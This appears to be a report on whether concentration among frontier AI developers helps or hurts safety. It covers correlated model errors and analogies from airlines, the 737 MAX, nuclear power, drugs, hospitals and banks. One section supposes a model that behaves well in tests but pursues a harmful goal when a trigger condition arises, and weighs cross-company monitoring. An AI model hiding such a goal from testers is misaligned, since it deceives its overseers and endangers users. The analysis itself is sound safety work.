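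Two outages in November followed the more usual pattern. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded 78 minutes of errors across Anthropic's current models, from Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. A customer who had planned to fall back on a different Claude model would have had little protection. Two days later, ChatGPT had problems for four hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Because the two outages didn't overlap, a business with access to both services could have switched to the working one each time. Many customers can switch at once only if the other providers have spare capacity.

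### Flaws that every user shares

The worry about shared flaws is older than modern AI. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. Security researchers often compare such dominance to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

An analyst quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that hackers would attack any alternative that became popular. Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was above 10 percent. This is a good reason to doubt that diversity reduces the number of attacks. But if five incompatible systems had equal shares, an attack on one would reach only a fifth of computers, and reaching them all would take five attacks.

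Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nobody attacks it and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

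Suppose two firms are choosing among three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer. Each firm's own recruiters rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms does so 60 percent of the time. Under one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Yet the best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time when both use it, compared with 11.6 percent when both rely on their own recruiters. This is because the second firm is less likely to hire a good candidate whom the first overlooked if both use the same ranking.

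The loss in this example is small, as *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives reason to expect. The paper calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at the people such systems judge, and widened the definition of monoculture to include similar systems as well as identical ones. They divided how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, 1 percent would be wrongly rejected by both by chance. If the actual share is 5 percent, the measure is 5.

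In one set of experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, and depended on how developers had adapted it to each task. A flaw in a frontier model therefore won't necessarily appear in every product built on it.

### Different companies, same mistakes

Two good models agree whenever both are right, so overall agreement is weak evidence of shared flaws. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models,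 even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to rank CVs and interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers that each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of that gap is harmless, because the models may all have ranked unsuitable applicants low.

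Newer models also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. In a smaller test with 15 models, errors correlated almost as strongly between models from different companies (0.46) as between models from the same company (0.53).

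How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the form of the question. Each question in a multiple-choice science test was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide shared weaknesses, because in a large group at least one model is likely to guess correctly. These counts are small, though, and some shared errors may be due to faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases in which models agreed on a supposedly wrong answer because the question was flawed.

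Shared errors also weaken the common precaution of having several models vote on an answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studied 12 models and 224 programming problems and found that voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

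Statisticians can express this as a number of independent opinions. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.52 among five models, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent ones. At that correlation, even a hundred models would be worth fewer than two.

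The correlation between models varies greatly from task to task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 other tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A buyer who wants an independent second opinion has to test the models on the work they will be used for.

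### Correcting a flaw for everyone at once

Defenders of monoculture point out that a single provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once. On November 23, Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after it first announced Claude's errors. A large provider may also notice rare faults sooner. If a fault harms one user in 100,000, a model with ten million users will produce about 100 cases. A model with 500,000 users will produce about five, which its developer could mistake for unrelated accidents.

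*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar argument about hiring. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 warning but now argues, with Hedden, that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether employers use one algorithm or 90. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results follow directly from one ranking.

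Hedden and Raghavan accept one of the critics' objections, that several equally good algorithms together contain more information than any one of them. A single system that combined them all could do at least as well, but they aren't sure anyone could build it in practice.

Their argument about jobs doesn't apply to accidents, because the number of victims isn't fixed. If every hospital's model recommends the same wrong dose, more patients suffer than if only one does. Correcting models centrally is also risky, because an update can spread a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one.

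### Does adding developers add diversity?

Having more developers protects users only if their models fail in different ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different sellers' names are weak evidence of different failures, because companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same tests. A tenth developer that distilled its model from one of the first nine might add very little protection. Developers may also share chip suppliers and data centres, just as many hospitals may depend on one drug factory. Similarity can also add to the danger before release. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, it makes companies more likely to deploy too early.

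Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write different versions of the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately written versions can still fail together.

But models do differ, and models that differ more tend to share fewer errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models probably write in similar patterns. On ten separate tests, the most different pairs had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The programming study also found that combining different models improved reliability more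 than combining several answers from one model.

Using the same tools doesn't always make people's work alike. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that the literal code of programming contest entries became more similar as AI assistants spread, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches converged.

### A hidden alignment flaw

Suppose a widely used model behaves well in tests but pursues a harmful goal when a certain condition arises. Its many users would give little warning, because they would have nothing to report beforehand. Every copy that met the condition could misbehave at the same time. The developer could shut down the copies on its own servers within minutes of finding out, but it couldn't undo damage already done or recall stolen and downloaded copies. The shutdown would also cut off customers who depended on the model and had no other to use.

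Whether more developers would help depends on whether one flawed model could cause a disaster or all of them would have to be flawed. Suppose three developers' models each have a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one model is flawed is 27 percent, and the chance that all three are is 0.1 percent. If half of each model's risk comes from a training method they all use, the figures are 19 and 5 percent. If the developers merge and keep one model with the same 10 percent risk, both figures are 10 percent.

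The merger makes people safer if one flawed model could cause a catastrophe by itself. It makes them less safe if the world could contain a flawed model as long as a sound one was available to detect the problem and take over its work, though having separate developers helps much less when they use the same methods.

A sound model also has to detect the flawed one. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. This is a reason to monitor a model with one from another company. But the models were grading answers to exam questions, and models that make the same mistakes in exams won't necessarily have the same harmful goals.

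## What happened to safety in airlines, aircraft manufacturing and nuclear power?

Much of the argument about competition and safety in frontier AI relies on mathematical models because the technology is too new to have a long accident record. Airlines, aircraft makers and nuclear operators have decades of data. Their worst accidents are also rare and severe, but their regulators can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor.

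### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, a federal board controlled American airlines' fares and routes. Congress then let airlines set their own fares and enter each other's markets, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. Critics feared that lower fares would mean less maintenance and training. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had made airlines less safe.

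Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested part of this argument on 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose defined an accident as an event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.17 were fatal.

Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident is expensive, and could itself be the reason for a bad year. In the model, an airline's expected number of accidents is

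D × exp(βm + other factors),

where D is its number of departures and m is its margin. The other factors include the length of its flights, its experience and the year.

Rose estimated β at −0.969. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percent fewer accidents to slightly more accidents.

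Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, in which case profit would not be the cause of the safety. Rose therefore also compared each airline with itself over time, and found a stronger link between profit and safety.

The link between margins and safety was clearest at smaller airlines. The table shows how accidents and incidents (hazardous events that stop short of an accident) changed with each extra percentage point of margin. The ranges cover results from different versions of the model. The incident data cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

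| Departures a year | Airlines | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 2 to 3% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 0.7% fewer to 0.2% more | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

The differences in accidents between these groups could be due to chance. The differences in incidents are too large to be chance, but some airlines may report incidents more carefully than others. Rose suggests that the largest airlines could borrow more easily in bad years, or that the FAA watched them more closely.

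Rose cites a study by William Evans of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 with a nearly identical but less precise estimate. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found a different pattern, in which accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that every 10 percent deviation from the target, in either direction, reduced the likelihood of an accident by 7 percent.

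In both studies, airlines well above their targets were safer, but the results differ for airlines well below them. Madsen's result suggests that managers are most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would be enough to reach the target, though he doubted that they make this trade consciously.

Rose found no increase in accident risk after airlines were deregulated in 1978. This is consistent with low profits causing accidents, because the effect of profit is small compared with the general improvement in safety. If competition had cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, Rose's main estimate implies about 5 percent more accidents. But the accident rate was falling by about 7 percent a year for other reasons, such as better aircraft and air traffic control, which would have offset that increase in about eight months.

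The same trend makes it hard to judge later mergers, such as United's with Continental in 2010 and American's with US Airways in 2013. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) refers to significant advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades, which include both mergers. But safety was already improving long before then, when there were more large airlines, so the mergers may not have caused these advances.

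Rose's main analysis also cannot measure the effect of the number of airlines, because it removes the effect of anything that changed for all airlines in the same year, including the number of competitors, technology and regulation. The evidence shows that an industry can admit new competitors without a visible rise in accidents if its safety regulator stays in place. It also suggests that if competition did reduce safety by squeezing profits, it would do so first at smaller companies. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, adds that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, so passengers choosing the safest airline probably contributed little to the improvement.

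### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large passenger jets. If they shared the market equally, its HHI would be 5,000, far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Yet fierce competition between them contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Democratic staff of the House committee investigated the crashes for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They traced the problem to December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines meant to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that his company was about to order hundreds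 of Airbus jets.

Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. The larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS used readings from only one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

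Competition gave Boeing a reason to save time and money throughout the programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from tests of the aircraft's electronics. Managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra airspeed indicator, partly because Boeing wanted to spare pilots of earlier 737s from simulator training.

The FAA should have been a check on these decisions, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. The law allows some of a manufacturer's employees, called "authorised representatives", to certify parts of an aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

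Commercial pressure and delegation worked together in Boeing's handling of MCAS:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
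- In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.
- In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

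No rule required the representatives to report the simulator result, and they didn't. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Competition gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, and the FAA had delegated much of its work to people whose careers depended on Boeing. Boeing would still have faced commercial pressure with independent inspectors, but they would have had less reason to keep quiet about its effects.

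Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside AI developers. They can see far more there than outsiders can, but they need a separate employer and a duty to report what they find.

Delegation had caused problems before the MAX. In 2013, regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board found that both the FAA and Boeing's representatives had missed serious faults. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. The House committee described the agency's failure as regulatory capture, but Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had followed the rules.

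The crashes had also cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, more than twice the $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to be careful, but its managers underestimated the danger, while the threat of losing American Airlines as a customer was immediate.

People who think concentration makes AI safer can cite Boeing as an example of racing. Boeing cut corners because a close rival was about to take a major customer. Without a rival, or with a lead of several years, Boeing could have taken longer and designed a new aircraft. This fits the models in which the closeness of a race matters more than the number of competitors.

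Their opponents can point out that the market was already highly concentrated. Airlines had only one other major supplier, and the FAA depended heavily on the expertise of the company it was supposed to check. The opponents can also blame Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. Current and former employees told the investigators that financial managers gradually gained power over engineers afterwards. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had intended to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

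The argument about racing has better evidence, since company records and the sequence of events connect Airbus's new aircraft to Boeing's decisions. The merger, by contrast, happened 14 years before Boeing chose to build the MAX, and many other things could have changed its culture in that time. Airbus also had just one main rival and put new engines on an old aircraft, yet by 2020 the A320neo had suffered no comparable crashes, so having two companies in the market can't fully explain what went wrong at Boeing. The case shows that reducing an industry to two firms does not stop them from racing, but it leaves open whether a third manufacturer would have made Boeing more or less careful.

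### Nuclear reactors under new owners

For its first four decades, the American nuclear power industry consisted of regulated utilities, most of which owned only one or two reactors. Regulators generally set the price of electricity to cover a utility's costs, so customers paid for much of the inefficiency. From the late 1990s, many states let power companies compete in wholesale markets. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to cover their costs from what they earned in those markets.

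*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) used 40 years of data to compare how well the reactors ran before and after these changes. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) reports that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a gain of 10 percentage points in operating efficiency. For example, a reactor that had produced 80 percent of its maximum output would now produce 90 percent. Most of the gain came from fewer days out of service.

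This study measured efficiency, and a reactor could run for more days because its owner had postponed repairs. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) therefore examined safety, comparing the change at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept. If fires fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at those the utilities kept, this method would attribute a fall of two to the sale.

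Safety improved after the sales, compared with the reactors that utilities kept. The improvement appeared in four measures:

- unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, but Hausman got similar results with several versions of the analysis. The raw counts also understate the improvement, because the reactors were running for longer and so had more time for something to go wrong.

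The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor had become expensive for its owner. Picker puts the profit from an extra hour of operation at about $120,000, so a 30-day shutdown would cost about $86 million, plus repairs. Hausman thinks this led the new owners to improve management and maintenance. But this incentive works only if the regulator is ready to shut down an unsafe reactor. An owner that expects to retire a reactor soon has less to lose from a shutdown and may skip repairs.

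Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Small faults may be a good guide to that risk, but an owner could get better at preventing the faults that cause shutdowns while neglecting a danger that might never appear while it owns the plant. Because an owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, Hausman concludes that strict safety regulation is always necessary.

The American results may not apply elsewhere. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the study of efficiency to reactors around the world and found that the effects of restructuring on reliability varied widely by country. The clearest successes were in the United States and Canada.

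Consolidation was part of the change in the American nuclear industry, but the industry remained fairly unconcentrated. Davis and Wolfram report that the three largest companies came to control one-third of nuclear capacity. Even if every other owner had been as large as those three, the HHI for reactor ownership could not have been above about 1,100. Frontier AI is far more concentrated by almost any measure.

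Neither study isolates the effect of having fewer owners. The sales changed who owned the reactors and how those owners earned money, and let some companies acquire large fleets. Hausman's explanation relies on the new financial incentives, which would have been much the same if 50 companies had each bought one reactor. The results are good evidence that the profit motive can be compatible with safety under a strict regulator, but they provide little evidence about whether fewer companies are safer than many.

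### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry had already found another way to improve safety. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), President Carter's commission on the accident recommended a new industry body, and operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

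INPO inspects each plant using teams that include its own staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. The teams then report to the operator's chief executive as well as the plant's managers. Members help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to a presentation by Wallace.

Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists several pressures on a plant with poor results. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which can affect what the operator pays for insurance. It keeps its assessments confidential so operators can be frank with inspectors, but others in the industry can still press a weak performer to improve. Operators also can't easily leave INPO. Devanney, a blogger very critical of the official regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

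Operators accept these inspections because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of a serious accident, so in Devanney's words they are "the effective insurers of each other". A meltdown could also turn the public against nuclear power and lead to costly new rules for every plant. If an accident at any plant would cost each operator $500 million, and inspecting all the plants cut the annual chance of one from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the inspections would save each operator an average of $2.5 million a year.

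The operators also had little to lose by helping each other. When they founded INPO, most were utilities with their own territories, so an engineer visiting from another utility did not work for a competitor. Even in today's wholesale markets, reactors rarely need to win sales from one another because they cost so little to run. Frontier AI developers do compete for customers, so one that let another's engineers examine its training methods would be helping a competitor.

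INPO works alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC sometimes did not issue a safety warning because INPO had already issued one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chair of a presidential commission considered a similar body for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

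INPO's contribution to safety is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. They also warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between safety and profit, which may require changes in regulation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place calls the improvement over the past 40 years remarkable but gives most of the credit to the plants' own staff.

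INPO also shows that more than a few companies can cooperate on safety. It had 27 members when the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it. In the simple repeated game, 27 firms would need a discount factor of at least 0.96 to keep cooperating, and they would have 351 pairs to verify. INPO avoided the need for pairwise checks by inspecting every plant on behalf of all the members. Cooperation was also easier to sustain than in the game because an operator that neglected safety could not take over the others' business, and would lose its own if the regulator shut its reactor. The three leading AI developers, by contrast, had reached no binding agreement to slow down.

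## What do medicines, hospitals, banks and inspection firms show?

Nuclear operators could inspect each other partly because they hardly competed for customers. Generic drug makers, hospitals, banks and inspection companies do compete for customers, and economists have studied how safety changes as that competition grows. The effect depends mostly on what buyers can see, what they want and whether companies can attract them with lower prices.

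### Generic medicines

A generic medicine is a copy of an existing drug. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets an American manufacturer sell one after showing that it is equivalent to the original, without repeating the long clinical trials. The law brought many new manufacturers into the market and lowered prices.

Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, asked whether competition had also lowered quality. They measured competition with data from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, and compared it with 12 years of recalls for manufacturing faults. The sample contained 939 recalls by 64 firms, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business.

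Drugs that faced more competition had more recalls for severe faults, where companies have little choice, but fewer for minor faults, where managers have more discretion. Plausibly, pressure on costs caused more faults and also made managers less willing to issue recalls they could avoid. If so, a count of all recalls would understate the damage. But drugs that attract many manufacturers may also differ in age, sales or difficulty of production, any of which could affect recalls.

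Ball later told a Senate committee that virtually nobody in the supply chain can tell a good generic from a bad one (*Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Ball, 2025). He described a study that matched generics by active ingredient, dosage form and route into the body. Those from Indian factories had over 50 percent more serious adverse events than those from American ones, and the problem was worst among older drugs with low profit margins. The study compared countries rather than numbers of competitors, so it supports the cost-cutting explanation only indirectly.

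FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality* similarly explains that buyers know a medicine met the minimum manufacturing standard but little else about the factory. Buyers therefore can't reward a company for reliable production, and they choose largely on price (Duke-Margolis, 2023). If two companies can sell a tablet for 5 cents and one spends an extra cent on maintenance, that company has to charge more for what looks like the same tablet.

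Poor quality also interrupts supply. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that FDA staff examined 163 drugs that first went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. They linked 62 percent of the disruptions to manufacturing or quality problems, and only a few to natural disasters or rising demand.

One of those rarer disasters showed the danger of relying on a single factory. In September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene stopped production at Baxter's plant in North Carolina, which made about 60 percent of the intravenous fluids that American hospitals used. Hospitals rationed fluids and postponed operations. The other suppliers would have had to increase production by 150 percent to replace the lost output. If five plants had each made a fifth of the supply and one had closed, the other four would have had to increase production by only 25 percent. Baxter's case is evidence about failures that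 hit everyone at once, but it offers little evidence about whether a dominant company is careless.

Better information might help competition improve safety in this market. Ball and his colleagues showed thousands of consumers and pharmacists drug labels with quality ratings out of five stars. Both groups preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. These were choices in an experiment, and the study had not yet passed peer review, but they suggest that customers would use a rating if they had one.

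### English hospitals before and after fixed prices

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice, under different rules. Researchers judged both attempts mainly by the share of heart-attack patients who died, because heart attacks are easy to identify and good treatment clearly improves survival.

In the 1990s, hospitals competed on price and quality for bulk contracts from public buyers, who knew little about quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Death rates were higher where competition was greater, and the gap was widest around 1995, when government support for competition peaked. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better technology.

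The timing makes a permanent difference between cities and the countryside a less likely explanation for the result. But the death rate may not represent the hospitals' work as a whole. The version Propper and colleagues published in 2008 found that competition also shortened waiting times. Hospitals may have moved effort from emergency care to waiting lists because buyers could judge waiting lists more easily.

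From 2006, patients could choose a hospital for planned treatment, and the government paid a fixed price for each procedure. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared trends in heart-attack deaths before and after that change. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between areas, the death rate fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster. That is an extra fall of about 2 percent a year, given an average death rate of 13.82 percent.

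The weak point of this study is that patients having a heart attack don't choose between hospitals. Cooper and colleagues assume that competition for planned operations improved management, and that better management also improved emergency care.

### Why the price rule matters

When prices are fixed, a hospital can attract patients only by offering something better. Suppose it receives £6,000 for an operation that costs it £5,000, and better care would cost £150,000 a year. If the hospital has no rival nearby, better care attracts 100 extra patients a year and earns £100,000, which doesn't cover the cost. With several rivals nearby, it attracts 300 and earns £300,000, so the hospital gains £150,000 by improving its care.

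When hospitals can change their prices, they can also win contracts by charging less. A buyer who sees the price but not the death rate will favour a hospital that cuts costs and care to lower its price. Having more rivals then gives each hospital a stronger incentive to make those cuts.

A fixed price helps only if it exceeds the cost of treating another patient. If the operation in the example cost the hospital £6,500, it would lose £500 on every patient it attracted. It would then have a reason to drive patients away with worse care, which would be easier if they had more rival hospitals to choose from.

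Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found signs of this after the same 2006 reform. They compared the share of patients readmitted as emergencies within 28 days at hospitals with many and few rivals. At a hospital with the average number of rivals, the reform raised this share by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from 5.72 percent, and by 0.30 points after knee replacements, from 1.9 percent. It had no effect on the share for heart bypass patients. Rough calculations suggested that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses.

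Moscelli and colleagues also found that the quality of emergency care was only weakly related to the quality of planned care, which undermines the assumption behind the heart-attack studies. Their results could also partly reflect a shift of effort, since deaths among emergency hip-fracture and heart-attack patients fell.

### American hospitals and mergers

American evidence also shows that fixing prices isn't enough to ensure that competition improves care. Gowrisankaran and Town (2002), in *Competition, Payers, and Hospital Quality*, studied deaths from pneumonia and heart attacks in southern California between 1989 and 1993. Death rates were lower where hospitals competed more for patients of private health plans, which negotiate prices, but higher where they competed more for patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, which sets its own prices. The two effects roughly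 cancelled out. Gowrisankaran and Town explain that hospitals have reason to shed Medicare patients if the programme pays too little.

Kessler and McClellan's national study of Medicare patients found a result more favourable to competition. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition Improves Quality and Lowers Cost*, the death rate for heart-attack patients in 1991 was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the least competitive quarter of hospital markets than in the most competitive quarter, and treatment cost about 8 percent more. Before 1991, competition had raised costs and had a less consistent effect on health. Kessler and McClellan think the spread of private health plans at the time partly explains the change.

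In the 1990s, New Jersey stopped setting hospital payments according to cost and switched to price competition. Volpp, Ketcham and colleagues (2005) compared death rates there with New York's. Among insured patients under 65, death rates improved by 0.4 percentage points less in New Jersey, though that gap could be due to chance. Insured patients did better in less competitive markets. Along with the payment change, New Jersey cut subsidies for treating the uninsured, so price competition may not have caused the whole difference.

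Reviews of the literature fit this pattern. *Competition among health care providers* reported in 2015 that competition mostly improved quality when prices were regulated, while studies of market-set prices found good, bad and no effects about equally often. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 later studies, mainly on how competition affects quality. Eight found that competition improved care, one found that it did harm, and five found mixed results or no link. Researchers still dispute some of the positive findings. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2019 that hospital competition benefits patients, but the Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* argued the same year that the authority's analysis could not support this.

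Studies of mergers are the closest match to the question of whether AI developers should combine. Hospitals often promise that a merger will improve care. A large American study found that patients' experience worsened moderately at acquired hospitals, while deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not change, Healthcare Dive reported. Nancy Beaulieu, the study's first author, told Harvard Medical School that these were averages and that some mergers may have helped.

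Mark Pauly and Lawton Robert Burns reviewed the wider research in 2025 and found no rigorous evidence that mergers improve quality. In Penn LDI's *From Secret Health Care Prices to Too Much Information*, they explain that a larger hospital group could learn from treating more patients, but only if each doctor or site handled more cases, which often doesn't happen after a merger. Similarly, a merger of AI developers could do little for safety if their safety teams kept working on separate models.

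### Banks

Deposit insurance gives banks an unusual reason to take risks. It repays customers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to avoid a reckless one. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) examined a system in which a bank's insurance premium also didn't rise with its risk. Yet that system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s.

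Keeley argued that limits on competition had made a banking licence valuable. A bank that failed would lose all its future profits, known as its charter value. Suppose a gamble has an 80 percent chance of earning a bank $30 million and a 20 percent chance of ruining it. The expected gain is $24 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $200 million, the expected loss is $40 million, so it refuses the gamble. If competition has cut those profits to $50 million, the expected loss is only $10 million, so it accepts.

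Keeley tested this on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, using their stock-market value to judge their market power. Banks with less market power held less capital and were more likely to default. But good management can also raise a bank's market value, so the comparison may overstate the effect of market power. Rose faced the same problem in studying airlines.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed" and showed that, in theory, less competition can make banks riskier. A bank with market power charges more for loans, which pushes borrowers towards riskier projects.

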